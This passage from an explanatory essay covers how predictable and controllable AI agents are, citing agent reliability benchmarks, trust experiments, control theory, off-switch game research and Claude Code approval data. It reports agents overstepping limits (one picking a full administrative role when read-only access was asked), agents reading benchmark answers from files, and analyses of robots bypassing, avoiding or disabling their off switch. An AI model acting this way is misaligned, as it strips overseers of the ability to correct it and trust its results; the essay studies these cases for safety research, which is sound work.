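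- p̂ is a candidate predictor, which turns the history into a probability for each possible value of V. It might be a person, a statistical model or the agent's own estimate of its chances.
- F_b is the family of predictors that fit the budget b. The budget can limit data, computing power, memory, time or the number of adjustable parameters.
- S is the penalty for a prediction that turns out badly. It should be a proper scoring rule, meaning one on which predictors do best, on average, by giving the true probabilities. For an outcome that is either a success (v = 1) or a failure (v = 0), one such rule is the Brier loss, (p̂ − v)², where p̂ is the predicted probability of success.
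- E averages the penalty over the situations that arise.

On this definition, a taxi can be predictable to its manufacturer, which has logged millions of trips, and unpredictable to a passenger on her second ride. A bigger budget can only lower Q, since it adds predictors to choose from. It is also easier to show that an agent is predictable than that it isn't. One good predictor is enough to prove the first, at least for the situations in which someone has tested it. Proving the second means ruling out every predictor within the budget, including those nobody has thought of. (There is a separate limit in computer science, where no general method can answer every question about every program.)

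Some loss remains however large the budget. Take a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. The best possible predictor says 0.7 before every toss, and its expected Brier loss is

0.7 × (0.7 − 1)² + 0.3 × (0.7 − 0)² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21

Predictions about an agent that succeeded at a task at random, 70 per cent of the time, would have the same minimum loss. If a real predictor has a higher loss, the excess comes from its own limitations, and a better predictor might remove it.

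Q alone is not a useful measure of an agent's quality. An agent that always fails has a Q of zero, because a predictor that always predicts failure is never wrong. The paper therefore recommends weighing unpredictability against the agent's performance.

### Six cars with the same average

The paper illustrates the definition with six imaginary driving systems, A to F, each with an average performance of 62.5 per cent. They differ in how their performance depends on the road and the weather. A predictor can do well for A if given only how winding the road is, and for B if given only how foggy it is. Predicting C and D requires both facts. For E and F, neither fact helps much in a simple formula, and there may be no pattern to find.

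The difference matters to a passenger even though the averages are equal. To simplify, suppose that A completes every trip on fairly straight roads, which account for 62.5 per cent of its trips, and fails on all the others. Somebody with a map can predict every trip with a loss of zero. Suppose that E completes 62.5 per cent of its trips at random, whatever the road. The best forecast for E is 62.5 per cent every time, which gives a loss of 0.625 × 0.375, or about 0.23. Both cars fail on three trips in eight, but the passenger can avoid all of A's failures by taking the train when the road is winding.

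The straight roads are A's "validity envelope", the conditions in which its success is predictable. The paper defines the envelope as the largest set of situations in which the predicted success rate is at least a threshold ω and the predictor's loss is at most a limit σ. The limit on loss is needed because the success rate is the predictor's own estimate, so an overconfident predictor could otherwise place every road inside the envelope.

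Average prediction scores work less well for failures that are rare and severe. If a car crashes once in 10,000 trips, a predictor that always forecasts a safe arrival has an average Brier loss of only 0.0001, even though it misses every crash. A designer could pick an indicator that gives crashes much more weight, but would still need enough real or simulated crashes to learn when they happen.

*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* argues that researchers should put predictability ahead of performance. It gives the example of two agents in a competition to navigate a simulated arena. The more accurate agent was much harder to predict, and the paper suggests that the weaker one could be preferable. That seems right only for users who can act on a prediction of failure, such as by giving the task to someone else. A passenger in a self-driving car who is already halfway up a mountain can't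 do that, and would be better off with the more capable car.

### People, agents and separate models as predictors

Results from the same competition suggest that a few relevant facts can make predictions much more accurate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* reports that Burnell and colleagues tried to predict whether each agent would complete each task. Guessing the most common result gave a Brier loss of 0.453. Using the average success rate of all the agents reduced it to 0.248, and using each agent's own success rate reduced it to 0.176. A model that also used the size, distance and position of the reward reached 0.154, and adding every other known feature of the task lowered the loss only to 0.148.

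An agent can also predict its own success. Zhou and colleagues compared the confidence of four versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, with the forecasts of a small separate model on a data-formatting job. The language models' own confidence predicted success slightly better, with a loss of 0.096 for the largest version against 0.125 for the separate model (lower is better). But GPT-3 had to attempt each task before its confidence was available, while the separate model could be used to reject tasks in advance. Rejecting tasks with a forecast chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

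In later work, Zhou and colleagues found that human judgments of a question's difficulty are a good guide to whether a language model will answer it correctly. Yet people made poor use of this when they had to spot the model's errors. So people may fail to use a predictor that is available to them, and a low Q doesn't guarantee that users will foresee failures.

### An agent that always says "90 per cent"

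When users rely on an agent's stated confidence, they need two things from it. The first is calibration, or agreement between stated confidence and the observed rate of success. Tasks on which an agent claims 80 per cent confidence should succeed about 80 per cent of the time. The second is discrimination, which means that confidence is higher on the tasks that succeed than on the ones that fail. Rabanser and colleagues score both on a scale from 0 to 1, along with the Brier score, which depends on both:

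- Calibration = 1 − Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|. They sort the N results into bins by stated confidence. For each bin b, n_b is the number of results in it, ȳ_b the success rate and c̄_b the average confidence.
- Discrimination is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Statisticians call it the AUROC.
- Brier score = 1 − (1/T) × Σ (c_i − y_i)², where T is the number of tasks, c_i is the confidence on task i, and y_i is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. It is 1 minus the average Brier loss, so higher is better.

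An agent that succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks and reports 90 per cent confidence in each is perfectly calibrated. Its Brier loss is 0.9 × (0.9 − 1)² + 0.1 × (0.9 − 0)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09, which looks excellent. But its confidence is the same for failures as for successes, so the user has to check all 100 tasks to catch the ten failures. Its discrimination is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin, because every pair of a success and a failure is tied and a tie usually counts as half.

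A second agent also succeeds at 90 of 100 tasks. It gives 80 of them a 100 per cent chance of success, and all 80 succeed. It gives the other 20 a 50 per cent chance, and half of them succeed. This agent is as well calibrated as the first, and its Brier loss of 0.05 is only 0.04 lower. But its user can catch every failure by checking those 20 tasks, which is a much larger benefit than the difference in Brier loss suggests.

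### Fifteen models, five runs each

Rabanser and colleagues applied these measures to agents built on 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. They used two sets of tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent talks to a customer and changes bookings. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used only the other 26. Excluding the faulty tasks changed measured predictability considerably, because an agent that is right and sure of itself looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

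Each agent attempted each task five times. Afterwards the researchers asked it to rate its confidence in its answer from 0 to 100. They measured outcome consistency as

C = (1/T) × Σ (2p̂_t − 1)²

where p̂_t is the share of successful runs on task t. A task scores 1 if all five runs agree, whether they succeed or fail. It scores 0.36 if one run differs from the other four, and 0.04 if the runs split three to two. An earlier preprint used a faulty formula. According to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team runs, it gave a score of zero to every task on which the runs were not unanimous, so consistency figures quoted from the preprint are too low. The team also discovered that agents could find GAIA's answers in a file in their own workspace or on copies of the test online, and blocked these routes for the final version.

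Over the two years, success rates rose steeply but overall reliability rose much less. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where Princeton reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models they replaced.

Calibration improved clearly. Older models often claimed high confidence in tasks they had failed, while newer ones, especially Anthropic's Claude models, give figures much closer to their real success rates. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA, where some of the latest models are worse than earlier ones. On GAIA, models have become better at estimating how often they succeed, but not at telling which tasks they have completed successfully. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that open-ended web searches contain difficulties that an agent can't easily anticipate, while the replies of τ-bench's simulated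 customer may give the agent useful hints. One exception is the top-ranked agent on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, which has a calibration of 0.97 and a discrimination of 0.80.

Figures for two OpenAI models on τ-bench, from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show the improvement on the easier of the two benchmarks to predict:

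| | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.795 | 0.829 |
| Calibration | 0.728 | 0.890 |
| Discrimination | 0.567 | 0.720 |
| Brier loss (1 − Brier score) | 0.305 | 0.156 |

Some of the fall in Brier loss comes from a higher success rate. Someone who knew only GPT-5.5's success rate and predicted 79.5 per cent every time would have a loss of 0.795 × 0.205, or 0.163. The model's own confidence does barely better. For GPT-5.2, predicting its average success rate every time would give a loss of 0.239, so a user would have made better forecasts from that average than from the model's confidence. These comparisons are rough because there were only 26 tasks.

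Rabanser and colleagues describe outcome consistency as low for all models. Across the 15 agents on the tracker, it ranges from 0.55 to 0.87. An agent would score 0.83 if one run in five went the other way on about seven of the 26 tasks. Even that much inconsistency can matter, since an airline that granted a refund to four customers and refused it to a fifth in the same position would find the difference hard to justify. An agent can also score high by failing consistently. The agent with the lowest success rate, 16.7 per cent, scores 0.80 because it mostly fails the same tasks each time.

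The consistency score for a single task can be rewritten as 1 − 4p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂(1 − p̂) is the Brier loss of a forecaster who knows the agent's success rate on that task, p̂, but nothing about the particular run. This loss is 0.21 for the coin and averages about 0.05 for GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, after an adjustment for having only five runs. The loss for the model's own confidence is three times as high. Only about a third of the model's unpredictability therefore seems to come from chance. The rest seems to come from not knowing which tasks it is good at, which a better predictor could learn.

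The study's idea of predictability differs from the definition of Q. Rabanser and colleagues test only one predictor, the agent itself, because people who use these models through the ordinary interfaces can't inspect the internal signals that other methods need. The resulting loss is an upper limit on unpredictability for any budget that includes asking the agent. The agent also rates its confidence only after finishing, which can help a user decide which answers to check, but by then it may already have cancelled a booking. A user deciding whether to hand over the task at all needs a forecast beforehand, and these results don't show how good such a forecast would be.

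Agents are also harder for users to predict because some models succeed less often when a user rewords a request, so good results with one wording may not carry over to another. In addition, agents tend to choose similar kinds of action on each run but take them in a different order. Someone who has watched an agent do a job once will have a fair idea of which tools it will use next time, but a worse idea of the order in which it will use them.

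### Whether people trust predictable agents more

Predictability might justify trust without affecting how much people trust an agent. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021) tested its effect on trust in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, using a computer game in which missiles fall on cities. An agent aimed the gun, but only the player could fire, and the player could take over aiming at any time. The 30 players were mostly postgraduate students.

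Two of the agents hit about 70 per cent of the missiles when playing alone, and two hit about 30 per cent. One agent in each pair was predictable because its aim was always off in the same direction, such as above and to the right, with some random scatter. The other's errors were entirely random. Each player also worked with a fifth agent that aimed perfectly. They played three 90-second rounds with each agent and, after every round, rated how far they could trust it on a scale from 1 to 11.

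Of the two more accurate agents, players trusted the predictable one more, rating it 7.82 on average against 6.28 for the unpredictable one. They also took over the aiming from it for 5 seconds a round, compared with 11 for the unpredictable one. Predictability made no difference to trust in the two less accurate agents, which scored 2.16 and 2.17, while the perfect agent scored 10.61. Players found the predictable one of the less accurate agents slightly less tiring to work with, but they hit fewer missiles with either of those two than with no help.

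Daronnat and colleagues conclude that people trust predictable agents more, but their data support this only for agents that are already useful. This makes sense, because being able to predict a bad assistant's mistakes gives people little reason to expect help from it.

Even for the better agents, it isn't clear that predictability itself produced the trust. Players destroyed 82 per cent of the missiles with the predictable agent and 72 per cent with the unpredictable one. They may have trusted the first more because they could anticipate its errors, or just because the game was going well. The researchers tried to make the two agents equally accurate and checked this with a statistical test. The test found no significant difference, but that doesn't prove there was none. If the agents were equally accurate, players were using the constant error in some way, perhaps by timing their shots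 to allow for it, and their higher trust was a response to a real advantage.

The experiment also involved predictability that people can see within a minute or two. An email assistant that fails on one kind of invitation in 50 might be just as predictable to a statistician, but its user could take months to notice the pattern. The missile game gives no evidence that she would trust the assistant more before she noticed it.

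### Agents that adapt

An adaptive agent adjusts its behavior to changes in circumstances that the people around it may not have noticed. That would explain the National Academies chapter's warning that adaptive automation may be harder to predict.

Predictability could be measured by how well people can predict an agent's success instead of its actions. Rabanser and colleagues describe a research agent whose search tool stops working halfway through a job. A good, adaptive agent tries again, switches to another search engine if that fails, and mentions in its report that one source was unavailable. A rigid agent might give up, or report that there was nothing to find. It is easier to predict which websites the rigid agent will visit, but the person waiting for the report will find the adaptive agent easier to predict, because its report will arrive whether or not the search tool fails.

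Tests of language-model agents partly fit this picture. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, and Rabanser and colleagues suspect that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a problem. They don't always treat variety as a fault, since a brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas each time would be consistent but not very useful, and they allow people to leave the consistency of an agent's steps out of its overall score. But the larger models' flexibility did not always make their results dependable.

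Predicting whether an agent will succeed is enough for someone who hands over a whole task and cares only about the result, but people who act alongside the agent need to predict what it will do next. Knowing that a self-driving taxi will reach the airport on time doesn't help a cyclist beside it, who needs to know whether it is about to turn left. For this reason, some designers shape a robot's movements so that they reveal its goal early.

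Predictability also depends on what counts as success. For the assistant that cancelled a meeting with its user's employer, the indicator of success could be a free Thursday, or a free Thursday with no important meeting cancelled. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* allows either, but someone has to think of the second indicator before anyone can measure it. Adaptive agents make this harder because they are more likely to find methods that nobody thought to rule out.

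An agent's record also goes out of date if the agent keeps learning. The definition of Q covers this in principle, since the history H includes everything up to the present, but the predictor then needs a steady supply of new results. In the missile game, each predictable agent's error stayed in the same direction for the whole session. If the direction had shifted slightly each round, players who had learned to allow for the error might have done worse than those who had learned nothing.

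Designers can reduce the conflict by letting an agent adapt only within fixed limits. An assistant might be free to rearrange internal appointments as long as it never cancels one with somebody outside the company. Its user can then ignore most of the variation in its behaviour and predict only whether it will keep to the limit. She may not learn much about that from its record, because an assistant that broke the limit in 3 per cent of weeks would still have about a one in 20 chance of going 100 weeks without breaking it.

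## What it takes for a person to control an agent

A user may be unable to tell from her email assistant's record whether it will keep to its limits, but she may still be safe with it if she can stop it when it doesn't. To control an agent, a person needs an input, such as a brake pedal, a typed instruction or a wall switch, and enough time to use it.

Often a person has the right control but not enough time to use it. Suppose a driverless taxi has an emergency brake for the passenger, and a child steps out 25 metres ahead while the car is doing 50 km/h. Hard braking stops the car in about 14 metres. A passenger who takes a second and a half to react will travel 21 metres before she touches the brake, so only the car's own software can stop it before it reaches the child.

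Engineers, logicians and philosophers define control differently, and their definitions can disagree about the same taxi.

### One joystick for two robots

Control theory is the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems such as aircraft and chemical plants. In its simplest models, the state of a system is a list of n numbers, x, which changes at each step according to the rule

x(t+1) = A x(t) + B u(t)

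The matrix A describes how the state changes without a command, u is the operator's command, and B describes the command's effect. The system is controllable if some sequence of commands can take it from any state to any other.

The engineer Rudolf Kalman devised a test for controllability around 1960. It uses a matrix whose columns are B, AB, A²B and so on, up to Aⁿ⁻¹B. B is the direction in which the latest command pushes the state, and AB is the direction in which a command from one step earlier has pushed it by now. The system is controllable exactly when the matrix has rank n, meaning that its columns include n independent directions.

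Suppose an operator has one joystick for two identical robots on parallel tracks. The state is their two positions, so n is 2. The robots stay where they are unless she moves them, which makes A the identity matrix, and each command moves both by the same distance, so B = (1, 1). Multiplying by the identity changes nothing, so AB is also (1, 1), and the test matrix is

| B | AB |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
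| 1 | 1 |

A person who moves two robots with one shared command can't steer them separately, because the system's controllability matrix has rank 1. If the robots start at 0 and 3 metres, she can send them to 2 and 5 or to 10 and 13, but they will always be 3 metres apart. A company has a similar problem when it needs to correct a single assistant but can change only one instruction, shared by all its customers' assistants.

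A second joystick would solve the problem. Making the second robot move twice as far on each command would leave the rank at 1, because B and AB would both be (1, 2). Suppose instead that a spring pulls the second robot halfway back to its starting line between commands. Then AB is (1, 0.5), and the rank is 2. To put the first robot at 1 metre and leave the second at 0, the operator gives the commands +2 and −1. The first command takes both robots to 2 metres. The spring pulls the second robot back to 1, and the next command leaves the robots at 1 and 0.

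Passing the test is weak evidence of safety. The test allows commands of any size and checks only whether the system can reach a destination, so an operator would pass even if she could reach her goal only by driving through a wall. It also assumes that the system responds to commands in a fixed and known way, which is a poor description of an agent that makes its own choices.

### Two buttons and a hidden state

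Logics of strategic ability allow for such choices by treating the person and the agent as players in a game. One of the best known is alternating-time temporal logic, which Rajeev Alur, Thomas Henzinger and Orna Kupferman set out in 2002. Its central formula, ⟨⟨H⟩⟩φ, means that H has a strategy that makes φ true whatever the other players do. For example, ⟨⟨user⟩⟩F stopped means that the user can make sure the agent eventually stops, and ⟨⟨user⟩⟩G ¬sent means that she can make sure it never sends a certain message. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so a formula about an emergency brake would have to include one.

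Suppose an agent has two buttons and is in one of two states:

| State | Left button | Right button |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent stops | Agent carries on |
| 2 | Agent carries on | Agent stops |

In each state, one of the buttons stops the agent, so a user who can see the state can always stop it. If she can't see the state, she knows that one of the buttons will stop the agent but not which one, and neither button works in both states. The original logic assumes that players can see the state, so it counts her as able to stop the agent. Later versions consider only strategies that make the same choice in situations the player can't tell apart, and under these versions she has no strategy that is sure to stop the agent.

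Control therefore depends on information. A light that showed the state would give the user control without any change to the buttons. Without a light, she could still press one button and then the other, if the first press did no harm and she had time for the second. A designer who can't provide a light could add a third button that cuts the power in either state.

Requiring a strategy to work "whatever the other players do" sets a high standard, because it treats the agent as an opponent. Hardly anyone can stop a car that might do anything. For most agents, the user's strategy only needs to work against everything the agent is at all likely to do. But someone then has to predict what that is, and if the prediction is wrong, the user may not have the control she thought she had.

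### Asking for a slightly less formal story

Nobody can write down the matrices A and B, or a table of states, for a large language model. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) adapts control theory's definitions to systems that can only be studied from outside. It treats a conversation as a control process in which the model's latest output is the state and the user's messages are the commands. An output is reachable from a given opening if some sequence of messages leads to it. The model is controllable on a set of outputs if it can reach all of them from every opening, or in practice from a large share of openings, such as 90 per cent.

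In one of their tasks, the user asks for a story with a certain level of formality, from 0 to 1, as scored by a separate program. After each attempt the user reports the score and says whether the story was too formal or too informal. To estimate what the model can reach from one opening, the researchers try many randomly chosen requests. The number of samples they need is

m ≥ max( N, log(δ/N) / log(1 − p) )

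N is the number of bands into which they divide the possible scores. They disregard any band that random requests reach with a probability below p, and δ is the accepted risk of missing one of the others. With ten bands, p = 0.05 and δ = 0.001, m is 180. They then repeat this for k openings and keep only the bands that the model reached from all of them:

k ≥ log(ε δ_C) / log(1 − α)

Here α is the share of openings that may fail, ε limits the error from bands that wrongly count as controllable, and δ_C is the risk of exceeding that limit. With α = 0.1 and both ε and δ_C at 0.05, k is 57. The whole test takes 57 × 180 = 10,260 conversations and gives an overall confidence of about 90 per cent. These numbers don't depend on how the model works inside.

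The researchers tested three small language models in five-turn conversations. None could produce every level of formality when the user simply asked for it. When the first request included five examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could, but SmolLM3-3B still could not. The models often overshot, responding to a complaint about stiffness with something far too casual. Larger models did better, but without examples, even one with 14 billion parameters missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with about 0.33 for random guessing. When asked for pictures with a specific number of objects from 0 to 20, the best image generator was typically off by three or four.

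A model can be controllable in this sense even if its results don't match the requests. If a request for 0.3 reliably produces 0.6, and a request for 0.1 produces 0.3, a user who wants 0.3 can learn to request 0.1. Cheng and colleagues measure separately how closely the results match the requests. This is the measure on which Qwen3-4B did better than Gemma3-4B.

Controlling the formality of a story is very different from getting an agent to leave a database alone, and today's leading models are far larger than the ones tested. The guarantee also applies only to the requests, openings and scoring program in the test. The paper suggests that one could divide outputs into just two bands, safe and unsafe, which would need fewer samples. But with p at 0.05, the test may miss an unsafe output that appears once in 100 requests, or an unusual command that would have stopped the agent.

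### Control without a hand on the brake

A person might meet either of these definitions without understanding what she is doing. She might press the correct button whenever a light comes on and have no idea what the agent would have done otherwise. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that such a person is "in the loop" but not in control. They are philosophers, and the phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners and governments in that debate wanted people to remain morally responsible for the use of force. The two philosophers looked for a kind of control that would make this possible, and identified two necessary conditions:

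- Tracking. The system responds to the moral reasons that the relevant people have, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If the reasons or the facts were different, the system would behave differently.
- Tracing. At least one person who designs, deploys or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have, and also understands that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

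Tracking, like the test for warranted trust, depends on what would happen in other circumstances. The paper gives the example of a program that classified photographs of wolves and huskies correctly by checking for snow in the background. Its answers tracked the snow rather than the animal, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Similarly, a taxi that stopped at junctions only because the cars in front stopped would not be tracking the reason for stopping.

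The reasons can belong to people other than the system's user. A self-driving taxi that keeps to the speed limit when a late passenger wants it to go faster can still be under human control, because it responds to the reasons of the people who made the traffic rules. Designers can also satisfy the condition by changing the system's surroundings. A car that can't deal safely with cyclists may be under meaningful control if it has its own lane.

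Tracing can fail even when everybody means well. In one of the paper's cases, the programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will take responsibility for using it. The commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. No single person both knows the limits and accepts responsibility, so nobody is well placed to prevent an accident or can fairly be blamed for one. The developers and users of an email assistant could easily end up in the same position.

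A taxi with no controls for its passenger can count as controlled under some of the three definitions and not others. It is controllable in the engineering sense if a remote operator can steer it anywhere. But if her video feed freezes, she no longer has a reliable strategy for keeping it out of trouble, and the passenger never had one. The taxi might still be under meaningful human control throughout, if it responds properly to the traffic rules and somebody at the company understands its limits and answers for them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deny that control requires someone close by who can step in. That seems right as an account of responsibility, but this kind of control does little to protect a pedestrian when the car has misread the road.

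Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems*, argue that tracking and tracing don't fully cover the moment-to-moment problems of people and machines working together, and that complete control is unattainable in open-ended settings. They propose adding responsivity, the ability to anticipate what is needed in varied situations and respond usefully. For example, a responsive system would detect that its user had missed a warning and alert her. Their method for measuring responsivity is still under development, so it isn't yet clear whether responsivity gives people more control.

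Meaningful control doesn't make a system good. On this account, a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack is guilty because he has meaningful control over the weapon.

### Refusing one prompt in thirty

People may want control for reasons that have little to do with using it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) let people choose between making forecasts themselves and using an imperfect algorithm. People were much more willing to use the algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, and they forecast better as a result. It made little difference how large an adjustment they could make, which suggests that they wanted some control but didn't much mind how much.

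This helped because the algorithm forecast better than they did. But a control that barely does anything could presumably make people just as willing to use a bad algorithm. A designer who wants trust to be warranted therefore has to check what a control does, as well as whether users like having it.

A person may also lose the ability to use a control that works. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge considered operators of automated industrial plants, whose job was to watch the machinery and take over when it failed. Skills fade without practice, and an operator who rarely runs the plant by hand gets little. She also has to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which is when she needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training their operators. (Handing control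 back to the driver of a partly automated car raises the same difficulty.)

More recent evidence comes from Claude Code, a software agent made by the AI company Anthropic that writes and runs computer code. By default, it originally asked for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of these requests, which might be reasonable if nearly all of them are harmless. The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which it replaced the text of one request per session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session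 and about 5 per cent among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests.

Anthropic had an interest in this result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most of the requests with an automatic check, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers were also working on somebody else's project in a test environment, and might have been more careful with their own files. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to explain unless people were paying less attention.

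Users approve some requests readily, but they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Plans come up less often than requests to run commands, and users can compare a plan with what they asked for. People may therefore have more real control by making a few decisions they understand than by making hundreds they don't.

A user's inattention can cancel out nearly all the benefit of an improvement in the agent. Suppose an assistant fails on one task in 100 and its user catches 90 per cent of the failures, so that one task in 1,000 goes wrong uncaught. If the assistant improves tenfold, to one failure in 1,000 tasks, but the user becomes complacent and catches only 13.6 per cent of failures, the rate of uncaught failures falls only to 0.86 in 1,000 tasks.

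People can also supervise an agent by watching it and stepping in. Blockchain News summarises an earlier Anthropic study of how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let it act without any approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users interrupted it particularly during complex tasks.

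This looks like a sensible change of method, but there are other explanations. The study, as it appears in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), notes that manual approval was the default, so some people may just have changed the setting to suit themselves. People who stay for 750 sessions may also differ from those who leave after ten. The interruption rate doesn't show how often users stepped in too late.

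### A robot that gains by being switched off

So far, we have assumed that the agent is indifferent to its user's controls. But an agent that pursues a goal may have a reason to interfere with them. A robot told to fetch coffee, for example, can't do so if someone switches it off. The robot doesn't need an instinct for self-preservation to resist being switched off, because staying on helps it achieve almost any goal.

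*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot tries to do what is best for this person but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action with value U to her, which is negative if the action would harm her. The robot can act at once, bypassing the switch, or switch itself off, which has a value of zero, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off.

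Suppose an email assistant is considering cancelling a meeting. It calculates an 80 per cent chance that this would help its user, with a value of 5, and a 20 per cent chance that it would harm her, with a value of −10. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2 on average. If the user always decides correctly, she will allow the cancellation when it helps and prevent it when it doesn't, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4. The assistant does better by letting her decide. In general, the advantage of waiting for a person who always decides correctly is

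Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0) }

In the example this is 2, the smaller of 4 and 2. It is never negative, and it is above zero whenever the robot is uncertain whether the action would help or do harm. The person's decision to press the switch is evidence that the action was bad, so a robot whose goal is to do what is best for her has no reason to stop her from pressing it.

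But people make mistakes. If the user decides correctly with probability q, waiting is worth 4q − 2(1 − q), which is more than 2 only if q is above two thirds. An assistant that was 99 per cent sure the cancellation would help should wait only for a user who was right more than 98 per cent of the time. A user who wrongly refused 3 per cent of good actions and caught only 13.6 per cent of bad ones would not be worth asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a toddler riding alone to preschool in a car that should not offer her a big red off switch. For people whose errors follow other patterns, *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) shows that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics.

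Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, confirm that a robot assisting a fallible person will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she values. But designers can't just make the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then know too little about what she wants to be much use.

### An error in the formula

The main objection to this approach is that people most need an off switch when something else has gone wrong, and a robot with faulty software may not be uncertain in the right way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example. A robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. One robot in ten has a sign error in its software and calculates 2 +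 52θ instead. That robot is still uncertain about θ, but it calculates that the risky action is worth at least 2 either way, so nothing the person tells it about θ will change its choice.

The disaster happens in 5 per cent of cases and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, which is more than the other cases can make up. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot can decide whether to obey it. If the designers make the robot shut down automatically on command, the person can achieve an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid the place where the switch works, the faulty version does so and the losses return.

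Carey argues that the original theorem, which he doesn't dispute, rests on unrealistic assumptions, because designers would have to make the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, with no errors in how it learns. He would prefer a guarantee that depended on less, such as the correctness of one small, verified module. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes a step in this direction. It argues that an agent maximising a single reward can't meet all the usual conditions for accepting correction in every situation, and proposes several rewards in strict order of priority instead. The safety rewards put hard limits on the agent before the reward for its task counts at all, though someone still has to write them correctly.

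There is a further problem when the robot and the person know different things. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, describe an assistant that has some code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and the assistant knows whether the code is of the older or newer type. All four combinations are equally likely. The table gives the value of running the code, and not running it is worth zero:

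| | Older code | Newer code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell which type of code it has. Her best policy is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, which is worth 1 on average. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs older code without asking and asks only about newer code. The assistant therefore bypasses a perfectly rational user whose interests it shares, because she, like the person with two buttons, lacks a piece of information. If the assistant could tell her everything it had observed, it could always leave the decision to her without any loss.

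Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information, or allowing only a little communication, can sometimes make the assistant defer to her less. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another weakness that the original paper had acknowledged. A robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, find out what it needs to know and only then decide what to do.

These models describe idealised agents that calculate the value of each action, which today's language-model agents may not do. Agents have still exceeded their authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in 2026, some of which affected outside organisations. In a smaller case inside Anthropic, the company's agent was asked to set up read-only billing access and chose a role with full administrative control of the account. According to Anthropic, the automatic check caught the mismatch and prevented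 the change. An agent can exceed its authority without resisting attempts to stop it, so these cases don't show that agents will protect themselves in the way the off-switch game suggests they might.

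## What transparency has to show, and to whom

An automatic check can stop an agent from taking too much authority only if it can see which role the agent has picked. People who oversee agents also need information, but a nurse, an engineer and an accident investigator need different kinds. Take a robot that carries medicines from a hospital's pharmacy to its wards. At least four things about it go by the name of transparency:

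- Disclosure of design. The manufacturer publishes how the robot works, how it tested the robot, and which parts of a building the robot can't handle.
- Visibility of current state. A screen on the robot shows where it is going and how much charge it has left.
- Explanation of decisions. A nurse asks the robot why it took the long corridor and gets an answer.
- Records for later audit. The robot keeps a log for anyone who has to find out why a delivery went wrong.

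A robot can have any of these properties without the others. The manufacturer could publish every line of its code and still leave the nurse with no idea why it is blocking her way. Another program might be able to use the code directly, as some negotiating agents do. Researchers also use the terms inconsistently. In *Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues*, Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues (2019) reviewed 32 papers and found "transparency", "explainability", "predictability" and several other terms used for much the same thing.

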